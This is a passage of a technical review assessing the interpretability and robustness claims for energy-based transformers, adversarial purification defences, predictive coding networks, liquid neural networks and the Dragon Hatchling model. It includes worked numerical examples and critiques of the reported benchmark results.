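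Later designers used one model to clean the image and a separate, ordinary network to classify it. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defences that do extra computation on each input and found that the reported robustness of all nine was too high. One of them cleaned images with an energy-based method. Its designers had reported 69.71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but Croce and colleagues measured 33.7%. That was still the largest improvement of the nine, because the classifier alone had 0% accuracy under attack. The method also made each classification 176 times slower.

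Diffusion models, which power many image generators, soon took over this role. They learn to remove noise from images, which amounts to learning the slope of an energy function without learning the function itself. DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, adds noise to an image to drown out the attacker's changes, then removes the noise. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), its designers reported 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack.

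DiffPure is hard to attack properly because computing the gradient through dozens of noise-removal steps takes more memory than most computers have. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, approximated the process with fewer, larger steps and averaged the gradient over twenty random runs. This attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84% and the accuracy of GDMP, a similar defence, from 75.59% to 24.06%. AutoAttack, which had exposed JEM's flaws, was too weak here and left DiffPure at 63.60% in their tests. *ADBM* (2024) later measured between 41% and 46% for DiffPure. Cleaning an image therefore protects an otherwise undefended classifier, but much less than the designers of these defences reported.

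### Energy-Based Transformers

By 2025 the idea had moved from images to language. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, trained transformers to judge a prediction instead of producing one directly. The paper was later an oral presentation at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The network receives the text so far and a candidate prediction ŷ, which gives a probability for each possible next token, and outputs an energy. The prediction starts out random, and each step improves it:

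ŷ ← ŷ − α · (slope of the energy with respect to ŷ),

where α is the step size. After a few steps, training compares the prediction with the actual next token and sends the error back through all the steps. This teaches the network to shape its energy so that moving downhill leads to the right answer.

The argument for this design is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Confirming that a path leads out of a maze is quick, for example, and the same check works on a larger maze. Results on small problems offer some support for this argument. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an earlier model, IREM, that solved harder algorithmic problems than those in its training data by minimizing a learned energy. But checking a maze is easy because its rules are exact and known, whereas an energy-based transformer has to learn its checker from examples,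 so the checker can be wrong.

The main claim by Gladstone and colleagues is that their energy-based language models improved faster than the Transformer++, a strong standard recipe, as data, batch size or depth increased. Their rate of improvement was up to 35% higher, but they started out worse. In one comparison with identical training set-ups, the energy-based model had a perplexity of 33.43 on text like its training data, compared with 31.36 for the standard model. (Perplexity is roughly the number of plausible options for the next token, so lower is better.) The energy-based model did better on three of four other datasets, including school mathematics problems, where its perplexity was 43.3 compared with 49.6 for the standard model.

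The advantage nearly disappears when measured by computation. According to *Transformers Energized*, a summary of the paper, the energy-based models needed about ten times as much computation to reach the same perplexity, and improved 3% faster as computation increased. If both models follow simple power laws and the exponents differ by 3%, each tenfold increase in computation closes only about 3% of the gap, so catching up would take more than thirty such increases. That extrapolation is too long to trust, but it shows that the 35% figure is a poor guide to how much computation the models need. The figure matters more if training data runs out before computing power does, which is the case Gladstone and colleagues emphasize. Their largest models had 800 million parameters, and they estimate that modern foundation models are about a thousand times that size and use a thousand times as much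 data.

The researchers also claim that the models can check their own predictions. A model can take more downhill steps, or produce several predictions and keep the one with the lowest energy. Using both methods improved perplexity on unfamiliar text by up to 29%. The standard transformer cannot spend extra computation on a single token. The benefit of choosing among predictions grew from 4–8% to 10–14% as training continued. In a test on matching brackets, the full method improved perplexity by 18.7%, but by only 0.19% when the researchers stopped randomly varying the step size during training.

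The energy was lower for easy words such as "the" than for hard ones such as "fox", but an ordinary language model's probabilities give much the same information. Video is more interesting because standard video networks have no such built-in measure. The energy was high while the scene was nearly empty and fell once a blue garment came into view. These examples are illustrations, and the main experiments did not measure calibration or resistance to attack.

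The energy doesn't make the network's parts easier to interpret either. *NRGPT* points out that it builds an energy into the transformer block, whereas Gladstone and colleagues obtain theirs from a standard transformer with modified attention. A person can watch that energy fall as the prediction changes, but explaining a particular value still means interpreting ordinary transformer weights.

Ten months after the paper appeared, Rudraraju noted in *Energy-Based Transformers* that no independent lab had published a replication, and none seems to have appeared since. *OpenEBFM* (2026) is a related language model, but it adds an energy output to a transformer that still generates tokens in the usual way, so its results would not settle whether the 2025 scaling rates hold.

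### Kona and the sudoku comparison

The company Logical Intelligence makes stronger promises for Kona, which it calls the first commercial energy-based reasoning model. On its product page, *Kona 1.0*, the company advertises "Certainty, Not Probability" and says Kona "replaces trust with proof".

The main public evidence is a sudoku demonstration whose figures all come from one company, Logical Intelligence. Its *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) reports that Kona solved 96.2% of hard puzzles in an average of 313 milliseconds. A group of language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, solved 2% overall, and the best of them solved 6.9%. Kona's computing time for nearly 13,000 solved puzzles cost about $4, while the language models cost about $11,000.

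The gap is evidence that writing out an answer token by token works badly for sudoku, but the comparison is uneven. Kona had been trained on sudoku, and the language models had no special training for it. The company also stopped the language models from running code, because they could have written a short program that tries digits and backtracks. It said that allowing code would have tested coding instead of reasoning, which is fair if the question is how the models reason. But anyone who needs a correct answer should compare Kona with that short program, which solves every valid puzzle. Kona failed on 3.8% of the test puzzles, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of certainty.

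### Written rules, learned scores and checked proofs

A person can write an energy function for a finished sudoku grid by hand. The function counts how many of the nine digits are missing from each row, column and box, then adds up the 27 counts. The total is zero exactly when the grid obeys the rules. Changing one cell of a correct grid raises the total to 3, because that cell's row, column and box are each missing one digit. Anyone can see from the counts why the energy has the value it has and, in this example, which cell is wrong.

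Kona learns its energy, so nothing guarantees that the energy is lowest for correct grids or that it divides into 27 meaningful parts. Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) nevertheless promises that Kona can identify "which constraint is being violated" and which step introduced the contradiction. The proposed method is reasonable, since Kona can score unfinished solutions and a sudden rise in energy after one step would suggest that the step was wrong. But it depends on the learned energy being accurate for unfinished solutions. Researchers could test this by planting known errors and counting how often Kona identifies the right one, but the company's posts report only how many puzzles it solved, how fast and at what cost.

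If separate software has checked that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, people can rely on the proof without knowing how the system found it, provided that it proves the statement they care about. Logical Intelligence reports a near-perfect score on PutnamBench, a collection of hard mathematics problems with solutions that software can verify. The company credits the result to Aleph, a program that coordinates Kona, language models and other tools. The proofs would be just as reliable if a language model had found all of them, and the company doesn't report how Aleph performs without Kona.

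The distinction also bears on an argument by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 for a related approach, according to Rudraraju. LeCun argues that language models are hard to control because they produce one token after another, and nothing in that procedure ensures that the finished answer meets a requirement. He proposes a system that predicts the consequences of possible actions and chooses the ones that minimize a set of cost functions, some of which are fixed safety rules written by the designers. The designers would then change the system's behaviour by changing a cost function, which is easier to inspect than behaviour spread across billions of weights.

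That is a good argument where people write the costs, but the design also relies on learned costs and a learned model of the world, and the written rules apply to that model's predictions. A rule that a robot must slow down near people is easy to read, but it does nothing if the model fails to predict that a person will be there. A thorough search can make this worse by finding plans that have a low cost only because the model is wrong about them, much as an attacker finds images that a classifier gets wrong. Gladstone and colleagues report that their transformers became less prone to choosing their own bad predictions as training continued. This is encouraging, but they tested it on predictions of text, not on plans with safety rules.

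## Predictive coding networks, visible errors and the problem of scale

A learned energy like Kona's is a single number for a whole answer, so it doesn't show what is wrong with the answer. Predictive coding networks also minimize an energy, but theirs is a sum with one term per unit. Each term is the squared difference between the unit's activity and a prediction of that activity, so a person can see where in the network the differences are large.

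Predictive coding networks come from neuroscience. In *Predictive Coding in the Visual Cortex*, Rao and Ballard (1999) modelled vision as a stack of layers, each predicting the activity of the one below. Prediction error units send upwards only the difference between the predicted and actual activity. After training on patches of natural photographs, some of these units responded strongly to a short bar and weakly to a longer one, as certain cells in the cortex do. Lines in photographs usually continue, so the higher layer predicts a long bar well and leaves little error. When Rao and Ballard switched off the feedback from the higher layer, the weaker response to longer bars disappeared.

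Such a network sounds easier to interpret than an ordinary one, because its error units should show which part of an image it has failed to account for. It also sounds more reliable, because predictions from higher layers could fill gaps and smooth out noise, and an unfamiliar object should produce large errors. Casnici, Frenkel and Dauwels (2025), in *Bio-Inspired Artificial Neural Networks based on Predictive Coding*, describe another attraction: the theory divides each error by the variance expected at that point, so unreliable signals count for less. But they call this weighting relatively unexplored. Learning the variances requires information that a neuron doesn't have locally, and training can become unstable when a variance approaches zero. Much of the later work leaves the variances out.

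### Settling first, learning second

When researchers use predictive coding to train classifiers, they usually turn the predictions round, so that each layer predicts the next one on the way from image to label. If zₗ stands for the activities of layer l and Wₗ for the weights leading into it, the energy is

F = ½ Σ |zₗ − f(Wₗzₗ₋₁)|²,

where f is the usual activation function. During training, the program fixes the first layer to an image and the last layer to the correct label. It then lowers the energy in two stages. With the weights held still, the activities of the layers in between move downhill until they settle. Then the activities stay put and the weights take one small step downhill. Both stages use only information from neighbouring layers, which is the main reason for calling the method more brain-like than backpropagation.

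Take a network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output, and no activation function. The input is 1, the weights are 2 and 1, and the target is 3. An ordinary forward run gives a hidden value of 2 and an output of 2, so backpropagation starts from a single output error of 1. In predictive coding, the output is fixed at 3 and the hidden value h is free, which makes the energy

F = ½(h − 2)² + ½(3 − h)².

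Its slope is (h − 2) − (3 − h). Starting from 2 with a step size of 0.25, the hidden value moves to 2.25, then 2.375, then 2.4375, and settles at 2.5. The network has split the error of 1 into 0.5 at each layer. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error it feeds into times the activity it carries. That gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the first weight and 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 for the second, where backpropagation would give 1 and 2.

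These visible errors don't locate the mistake. When the network is at rest, the hidden error always equals the output error multiplied by the weight between the two neurons. If the second weight is changed to 10 and the target to 21, the network settles with an error of about 0.099 at the hidden neuron and 0.0099 at the output. The hidden error is ten times as large, but that doesn't mean the first weight is at fault. Raising the first weight from 2 to 2.1 would fix the answer, and so would raising the second from 10 to 10.5. The errors show how the network will share out the correction, as the gradients in backpropagation do.

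### How close it is to backpropagation

Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *Neural Computation*, showed that the two methods nearly coincide when the label pulls only weakly on the rest of the network. Casnici and colleagues explain that a weak pull leaves the activities close to their forward-run values, so the weight changes are small copies of backpropagation's and can be scaled back up. In the example, multiplying the output term of the energy by 0.01 makes the hidden value settle at about 2.01 instead of 2.5. After rescaling by 100, the weight changes are 0.99 and 1.99, close to backpropagation's 1 and 2.

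Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley extended the result to convolutional and recurrent networks in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (2022). They held every prediction at its value from the forward run while the errors settled. In the example, the output error then stays at 1, the hidden error grows to 1, and the weight changes are exactly 1 and 2. Rosenbaum showed in *On the Relationship between Predictive Coding and Backpropagation* (2022) that if the predictions are held fixed in this way and the step size is one, the errors match backpropagation's gradients after as many steps as the network has layers. If the predictions are not held fixed, the two methods generally give different updates.

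This encouraged neuroscientists because it suggested how a brain might obtain something like backpropagation's gradients from local signals. It was less encouraging for anyone hoping for networks that are easier to interpret, because the closer the weight changes are to backpropagation's, the less reason there is to expect the trained weights to look different.

### What the errors show once training is over

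When a classifier is in use, there is no label to hold its output fixed. With the output y left free, the energy in the example becomes ½(h − 2)² + ½(y − h)², which reaches zero at h = 2 and y = 2. In a network of any size, the first hidden layer can match its prediction exactly, then the second can match the prediction made from the first, and so on to the output. A sum of squares can't go below zero, so the network settles into this state, which is the same as the ordinary forward pass and has zero prediction error at every layer.

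The error units stay silent for every input, whether it is a clear photograph, an adversarial example or a screen of random noise, so they can't be used to detect a strange image or explain a wrong answer. The rest is an ordinary network, no more readable than one trained by backpropagation, and an attacker can follow its gradients in the usual way.

Cardoni and Leroux (2025), in *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation*, put this equivalence to practical use. They trained a small convolutional network, VGG5, on CIFAR-10 with backpropagation, turned all the images upside down, and continued training with predictive coding. They could switch methods because both train the same network. It reached 87.7% accuracy on the upside-down images, compared with 87.2% when they used backpropagation for both stages. This result is evidence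 about retraining on labelled data, but it is little evidence of robustness to altered images that the network has not been trained on.

One could bring the errors back by fixing the output to a guessed label and letting the network settle. In a linear network with a single output, this adds no information, because the settled energy ranks guesses exactly as their distance from the network's output does. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) gives this energy as the ordinary squared loss divided by a number that depends only on the weights. In the example that number is 1 + 1² = 2, so a guess of 3 has a loss of 0.5 and an energy of 0.25, and a guess of 5 has a loss of 4.5 and an energy of 2.25. Nonlinear networks might behave differently, and a test could compare their settled errors with the confidence of an ordinary classifier.

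The argument doesn't apply to the generative form, which keeps Rao and Ballard's direction. *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (Stenlund, 2025) describes a version in which the image is fixed at the bottom, the layers above predict it, and a readout at the top gives the label. Suppose a single hidden value h predicts that two pixels both equal h. For pixels of 2 and 2, h settles at 2 with no error. For pixels of 3 and 1, h also settles at 2, but with errors of 1 and −1, which show where the image doesn't fit the pattern. In this form the error units stay active after training, and those for the pixels form a picture of what the network failed to reconstruct.

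Being able to see a predictive coding network's errors is a real but limited gain in transparency. An ordinary autoencoder, which compresses an image and redraws it, provides the same kind of picture, so any benefit should be measured against a comparable autoencoder. Redrawing errors are also weak evidence on complex photographs, as Frosst and colleagues noted for capsules. The hidden values also have no labels. In a network with one hidden layer, doubling every hidden value and halving every weight leaves all the pixel predictions and errors unchanged. Errors in higher layers are differences between these unlabelled numbers, so seeing them is of little use until someone has worked out what the numbers stand for.

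### Networks that keep the feedback running

The best-known network with active error units is PredNet, which Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2016) introduced in *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*. Each layer predicts its own input at the next video frame, compares the prediction with the actual input, and passes the difference to the layer above. Backpropagation trains the whole network. After training on video from a moving car, PredNet predicted the next frame in a different set of driving videos with a mean squared error of about 0.0031. Repeating the last frame gave an error of 0.0080, and a more conventional recurrent network gave 0.0037.

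PredNet predicts video well, but its results are fairly close to the conventional network's. A version trained to reduce only the errors in the pixels did slightly better on this test than one trained to reduce the errors in all its layers, which counts against the idea that errors at every level are what matters.

In *PredNet and Predictive Coding* (2020), Rane, Szügyi and colleagues examined PredNet both as a video model and as an implementation of predictive coding. They concluded that it doesn't fully follow the theory's principles. One departure is that PredNet's higher layers receive and predict features of the errors below them, whereas those in Rao and Ballard's model predict the activity itself. The researchers also gave the network the type of action in each video, expecting this high-level knowledge to improve low-level predictions. It helped with synthetic videos but not with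 a harder collection of real ones. Giving the top layer this information should have helped with the real videos too if the layers had formed the hierarchy that the theory describes.

Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) tested reliability more directly in *Predify*. They added feedback connections to two image classifiers already trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, and left the original weights unchanged. They trained these connections to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above. In use, the network first runs forward as usual. Then, over several steps, each layer blends the signal from below, the prediction from above and its own previous activity, with a correction that reduces the reconstruction error. This improved accuracy on corrupted images and resistance to several attacks.

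The comparison isolates the effect of feedback well, because the forward weights are the same before and after. For random noise, a separate study also makes the result plausible. In *On the Role of Feedback in Image Recognition under Noise and Adversarial Attacks*, Alamia, Mozafari and colleagues (2023) used an optimizer to set the weight of the feedback, and that weight increased with the noise.

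The evidence on adversarial attacks is weaker. The baseline was an undefended network, which is a low standard. The re-tests by Croce and colleagues also give reason to doubt robustness that comes from extra computation at test time. A convincing test of Predify would include attacks that use gradients through every feedback step, attacks based on the forward pass alone, and a comparison with an adversarially trained network.

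Active inference extends the same theory to action. An agent keeps a probabilistic model of its surroundings and chooses actions it predicts will bring wanted or informative observations. Researchers at the company VERSES have argued that such agents are explainable by design, notably in *Designing Explainable Artificial Intelligence with Active Inference* (Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, 2023). The argument is reasonable where people have named the model's variables, because they can then look up what the agent believes and why it prefers one action over another. However, the paper proposes a design and reports no experiment.

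*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's later system, which learns its model from experience. The system mastered simple video games within 10,000 steps each and generally outscored two deep-learning systems. Researchers can draw the model's objects and their typical movements on the screen. This is better evidence than the proposal offered, because the model's parts correspond to things a person can see. But the games consist of a few coloured shapes, and the researchers didn't test whether people could use the display to predict the system's next move.

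### Learning with less interference

The strongest claim for predictive coding as a training method concerns the settling stage. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring Neural Activity before Plasticity as a Foundation for Learning beyond Backpropagation*, call it prospective configuration because the activities move towards the values they should have after learning, and the weights then change to match. In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured and it hears nothing, though it can still smell the salmon. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell.

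For example, suppose an input of 1 feeds a hidden neuron through a weight of 1, and the neuron predicts both sound and smell through weights of 1. The targets are 0 for sound and 1 for smell. Backpropagation lowers the sound weight and also the shared weight from the input, so the smell prediction drops as a side effect. In predictive coding, the hidden value first settles at ⅔. This makes the smell prediction ⅓ too low, so the smell weight rises, while the other two weights fall. With a learning rate of 0.5, one update lowers the sound prediction to 0.65 and the smell prediction to 0.93. If we choose backpropagation's learning rate so that the sound prediction also falls to 0.65, the smell prediction drops to 0.81.

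The mechanism is sound, and in simulations by Song and colleagues, networks trained with predictive coding learned faster when they saw one example at a time and forgot less when they alternated between tasks. This would be a useful kind of reliability during training, but it doesn't change what the finished classifier does with its error units. The networks tested were also far smaller than those in practical use.

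Others have had mixed results. Innocenti's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, is sympathetic to the method but says that its claimed advantages, such as faster training, "have not been consistently observed". Later theory by Innocenti and colleagues suggests one reason. They traced a speed advantage to networks that are deeper than they are wide and start from small weights, where backpropagation can get stuck on flat stretches of the loss. But such networks become unstable as they get deeper or wider.

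### Why depth was a problem, and what fixed it

*Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks – Made Simple* (Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gave the field a common set of tests. In those tests, according to Seely and Gould's *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (2026), predictive coding matched backpropagation on small and medium image tasks but fell well behind in deeper networks. Cardoni and Leroux, who used the benchmark's software, saw the same pattern. Trained from scratch on the inverted CIFAR-10 images, VGG5 reached 86.5% with predictive coding and 88.2% with backpropagation, and predictive coding did worse with the deeper VGG9 than with VGG5.

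The error travels slowly through the network. If settling starts from the forward run, every error is zero except the one at the output. At each step, the output error's effect moves back one layer and is multiplied by the step size and the weight between the layers. With weights of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the first change in the fifth layer from the output is 0.1⁵, or a hundred-thousandth, of the output error. Further steps let more of the signal through, but each takes more computation. The delay is a problem for training and also for reading the errors, because a small error in an early layer may just mean that the signal hasn't arrived yet.

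Innocenti's 2025 thesis presented μPC, which made it possible to train networks of more than 100 layers on simple classification tasks with little tuning. It uses residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, and scales the corrections according to the network's size. The version that Innocenti and colleagues analysed in 2026 keeps the activities from growing out of control by dividing each correction by the square root of width times depth, which is 128 for a network of 128 layers with 128 neurons each.

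Several groups then tried to speed up the slow signal. *Error Highways* (Mohammadi and Ororbia, 2026) connects selected hidden layers directly to the output error, and reports training networks of up to 128 layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Seely and Gould's method, PC-ALM, keeps a running total of each layer's past errors and uses it to shift that layer's prediction. In the worked example with a target of 3, the total grows until the hidden value has returned from 2.5 to 2. The total is then 1, the same signal that backpropagation would have sent.

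Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026), in *SpatialPC*, compared several of these methods on chains of 128 layers. These are the accuracies on MNIST after one pass through the training images, where guessing gives about 10%:

| Neurons per layer | Backpropagation | Standard predictive coding | μPC | PC-ALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38.8% | 9.5% | 18.7% | 37.9% |
| 32 | 87.8% | 9.0% | 61.0% | 85.8% |
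| 128 | 93.4% | 9.9% | 84.1% | 92.3% |

Standard predictive coding learned nothing at this depth, at any width. PC-ALM came within about two points of backpropagation in these three rows, and μPC improved steadily as the layers widened.

Prada and colleagues instead changed the wiring, arranging 256 groups of neurons on a grid with shortcuts. Every group was within 18 connections of the output, although the longest path had 255. With eight neurons per group, this network scored 83.0%, compared with 38.8% for the best chain with eight neurons per layer. The comparison is loose because the grid network had more connections and twice as many groups as the chains had layers. It was also trained in smaller batches, which doubled the number of weight updates per pass. With 128 neurons per group, the grid network reached 97.64% after twenty passes, and a 128-layer chain trained by backpropagation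 reached 97.55%.

These experiments show that predictive coding can now train very deep networks, but they are a poor test of whether it can train useful ones. An error of 2.4% on MNIST is about six times that of the much shallower convolutional network in the 2017 capsule paper. In June 2026, Mohammadi and Ororbia still described the field as largely confined to shallow networks and simple benchmarks. Prada and colleagues list some exceptions, such as residual networks of 1,000 layers and a VGG network trained on ImageNet. Innocenti and colleagues also ran convolutional networks on ImageNet and small transformers on Shakespeare's text, but for only 100 training steps. This was partly because the deepest models in their study needed up to 100,000 settling steps to reach equilibrium. They expect large gains in efficiency to come mainly from analog hardware that settles physically, but it is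 not yet known whether predictive coding will work on such hardware.

In the same work, Innocenti and colleagues found that scaling predictive coding stably makes it more like backpropagation. They proved for linear networks that, among the scaling rules they considered, those that keep predictive coding stable while its layers keep learning are the same as backpropagation's. Under those rules, the difference between the two methods' weight changes shrinks in proportion to the network's depth divided by its width. In short runs on nonlinear networks, the two methods also agreed almost perfectly, provided that the network was much wider than it was deep and the activities had time to settle. Large language models are typically at least ten times as wide as they are deep.

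PC-ALM computes the same gradients as backpropagation by a different method, and Seely and Gould acknowledge that it loses prospective configuration at convergence as a result. They suggest letting the running totals decay slowly, which would keep some of the benefit of prospective configuration but make the gradient less exact. With either version, the classifier in use is still a single forward pass with no errors to read.

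## From a 19-neuron driving network to brain-inspired language models, 2020–2026

Making a network very small is a simpler way to make it readable than exposing its errors. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that steered a car with 19 artificial neurons, in a layout loosely based on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Few designers of brain-inspired networks have promised transparency so explicitly. Hasani claimed that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified", and added that larger deep learning models could not achieve this (reported in AIhub, *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control*, 2020). In *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018), Lechner had already claimed "interpretable dynamics at the cell level" for an earlier version.

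### The liquid neuron and the worm's wiring

The network uses liquid time-constant neurons. The state x of such a neuron changes continuously, and with one incoming synapse its rate of change is

dx/dt = (x₀ − x)/τ + (w/C) σ(z) (E − x).

The first term pulls the state back to its resting value x₀, and τ sets how long this takes. The second term pulls the state towards E, the synapse's target value. The strength of this pull is w/C multiplied by σ, which rises from 0 when the sending neuron, whose state is z, is silent to 1 when it is fully active. The synapse excites the receiving neuron if E is above the resting value and inhibits it if E is below. Each additional synapse adds another such term.

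Suppose the resting value is 0, τ is one second, w/C is 3 per second and E is 1. If the sending neuron is silent, the state drifts back to 0 with a time constant of one second. If the sending neuron is fully active, the equation becomes dx/dt = 3 − 4x, so the state settles at 0.75 with a time constant of a quarter of a second. The input changes both where the neuron settles and how fast it responds, which is why the designers call the time constant "liquid".

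The order of the layers is copied from the worm. Signals pass from 32 input features to interneurons, then to command neurons, which also connect to one another, and finally to a motor neuron that sets the steering. Within these rules, a program draws the individual connections at random instead of copying the worm's. Grosu, in *Neural circuit policies*, counts 253 synapses, about a quarter of the 969 that would exist if every feature and neuron fed every neuron. Each synapse has four adjustable numbers and each neuron has three, so the controller has roughly 1,070 in total. The researchers set them by gradient-based training on recordings of human drivers.

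### What people could read from it

The researchers replayed recorded drives through the network and plotted each neuron's activity at the car's position on the road. A neuron that becomes active only in left-hand bends is easy to spot in such a plot. They also plotted how each neuron's response speed varied along the route. With 19 neurons, a person can look at every plot and trace any change in steering back through a few dozen synapses.

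This improves decomposability, but the plots show only when a neuron is active, not its role in a decision. Two neurons might both be active in left-hand bends although only one affects the steering. Silencing each neuron in turn and measuring the change in steering would show which neurons affect it.

The larger limitation is that an ordinary convolutional network computes the 32 features from the camera image, and nobody can read that network directly. It is far bigger than the controller, whose 19 neurons and their synapses hold little more than 1% of the system's roughly 80,000 trainable parameters. The full system is still small for a driving network, and Yuan (2020) reports that it was 63 times smaller than the leading convolutional network it was compared with. But a person who traces a steering error back to, say, feature 17 then has to find out what feature 17 responds to in the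 image. If the system mistakes a shadow for the edge of the road, the error occurs in the convolutional network rather than the controller.

The researchers used saliency maps for that part, as Farsang and Grosu later did for their own successors to this design. Hasani said the maps showed the network attending to the kerb and the horizon, but saliency maps also work on conventional networks.

Grosu also claims that the network generalizes better and is more robust than networks orders of magnitude larger. The researchers tested robustness by adding random noise to the camera image and counting crashes, which is a sensible test for a car but much milder than a deliberate attack. None of the networks trained on public roads generalized well to the private test track, which was narrower and had no lane markings, so the researchers trained every network for the driving test on recordings from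 that track.

### What remains of the liquid neuron at Liquid AI

Hasani, Lechner and two of their co-authors later founded Liquid AI, which builds language models. By then the claims for liquid networks had grown. A 2021 article from their MIT laboratory was titled *These neural networks know what they're doing*. The company's name "pays homage to our roots in dynamic and adaptive learning systems", according to its *Liquid Foundation Models*.

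Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company chose the architecture of its second generation of models. An automated search assembled candidate models from many kinds of building block, trained them, and timed them on a phone and a laptop. The blocks included CfC and Liquid-S4, two descendants of the liquid neuron, but the search repeatedly left both out. The resulting design uses short convolutions for most layers and ordinary attention for the rest. Adding other blocks to this mixture did not improve overall quality and usually made the models slower or larger in memory.

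A short convolution in these models mixes each token with the two before it. For each token, the layer computes three vectors B, C and h from the input. It multiplies h by B, entry by entry, applies the convolution, and multiplies the result by C. The vectors B and C act as gates, which let some numbers through and hold others back depending on the input. Gates have been common in recurrent networks since the 1990s, though these could be seen as distantly related to a neuron whose response speed depends on its input. The models no longer use the differential equation, the time constants or the worm's wiring.

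The newest models have moved closer to the standard transformer. Among the LFM2 models without separate expert sub-networks, the largest uses attention in 8 of its 30 layers, and the others use it in 6 of 16. The first LFM3 model uses attention in 11 of its 24 layers and convolutions in the other 13, according to Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026).

The search ranked candidate architectures by quality, response time and peak memory, not transparency. Liquid AI promotes its recent models in the same terms. *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) presents a model with 24 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active for each token, as fast and private because it runs on the user's own device. Choosing an architecture on these criteria is a reasonable business decision, and the search is unusually good evidence about what liquid blocks contribute to a small language model's performance. But nobody measured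 readability, so the search doesn't show whether a language model made of liquid neurons would have been easier to understand.

### The Dragon Hatchling

While Liquid AI was dropping the biological parts of its models, the company Pathway put a brain analogy at the centre of a language model. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as a network of neurons on a graph, "designed for interpretability". The graph has two sets of connections. Training fixes one set, as in any network. The other starts empty with each new text and serves as working memory.

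The working memory follows Hebb's principle, as Hopfield's network did. If neuron i is active with strength yᵢ and neuron j then becomes active with strength xⱼ, the synapse between them grows by yᵢxⱼ. For example, activities of 0.5 and 0.8 while the model reads about the British pound would strengthen the synapse by 0.4. When neuron j becomes active again later in the text, it adds support for neuron i in proportion to the synapse's strength. A person who knew what the two neurons stood for could therefore read from the synapse what the model had picked up from the text so far.

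This working memory is a form of attention. Unlike in a transformer, a single vector x serves as both query and key, and there is no softmax, so the result of attention at time t is

aₜ = Σ vₛ (xₛ · xₜ),

where the sum runs over earlier tokens s and vₛ is the value stored with each. Without the softmax, the program can add up the products of vₛ and xₛ as it reads and keep only the total. Engineers call this linear attention. The memory then stays the same size however long the text is, but old entries interfere with new ones, much like crosstalk in a Hopfield network. Kosowski and colleagues estimate that a layer with n neurons can tell apart somewhere between √n and n facts, depending on how similar they are, and they found that old entries have to fade in long texts.

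Two further properties are meant to make the neurons readable. A neuron's activity can't be negative, so it can stand for the presence of something, and only about 5% of neurons are active at a time. The model with 25 million parameters has 32,768 neurons, so about 1,600 are still active for each token.

BDH-GPU, the version that Kosowski and colleagues trained, uses a learned matrix to compress the activity of all its neurons into 256 numbers, and its memory stores 256 numbers for each neuron. The graph would need a separate number for each synapse, or about a billion for 32,768 neurons, so each number in BDH-GPU's memory summarizes 128 synapses on average. The 256 compressed numbers also serve as shared channels through which the neurons communicate. The researchers compare this to a radio broadcast, whereas the graph version has separate wires. The researchers proved that the graph can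 reproduce BDH-GPU's calculation, apart from the placement of some normalization steps, provided that every neuron can form a synapse with every other. Ordinary backpropagation sets the permanent weights.

The proof makes the graph a valid description of the trained model, but it weakens the promise that a person can read individual synapses. To inspect one, researchers must record the activity of its two neurons and recalculate the strength the synapse would have had. Two different patterns of synapses can also compress to the same 256 numbers, and the model then treats them identically.

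### One currency synapse

Kosowski and colleagues reconstructed the synapses in one layer of a model trained to translate the proceedings of the European Parliament. They searched for synapses whose strength distinguished sentences about a concept from other sentences, and presented one for currencies and one for countries. Both responded in English and French. The currency synapse, for example, grew stronger after "British Pound" and "livre sterling".

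They then tested the currency synapse on 100 sentences written by ChatGPT, half about European currencies and half about European politics with no mention of currencies. When one sentence is picked at random from each half, the currency sentence gives the synapse the higher value about 95% of the time. The new sentences mattered because a search through so many synapses would turn up some that separated the original sentences by luck.

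The result is good evidence that this synapse responds to money in some way. It might also respond to prices, banks or trade, which sentences about politics would not reveal. The researchers did not remove the synapse to see whether the model got worse at translating currency names, and two examples are too few to estimate what share of the synapses have a meaning people can name. Pathway's *Baby Dragon Hatchling*, the page that accompanies the published code, nevertheless says the model "retains full interpretability" and does so "at any scale".

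Another experiment measured how many neurons were active while a model read a random eight-letter word several times. In the second layer, between 4% and 7.5% were active while the word was new, and about 2.5% once it was being repeated. The number of active neurons is therefore a rough measure of how unexpected the text is, as are an ordinary language model's probabilities.

The paper compares models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters with GPT-2-type transformers, a design from 2019. Trained on the same data, a variant of BDH-GPU with extra gates matched the transformers on translation at every size tested. The paper measured performance by how well each model predicted the next character, a much narrower test than those used for current language models.

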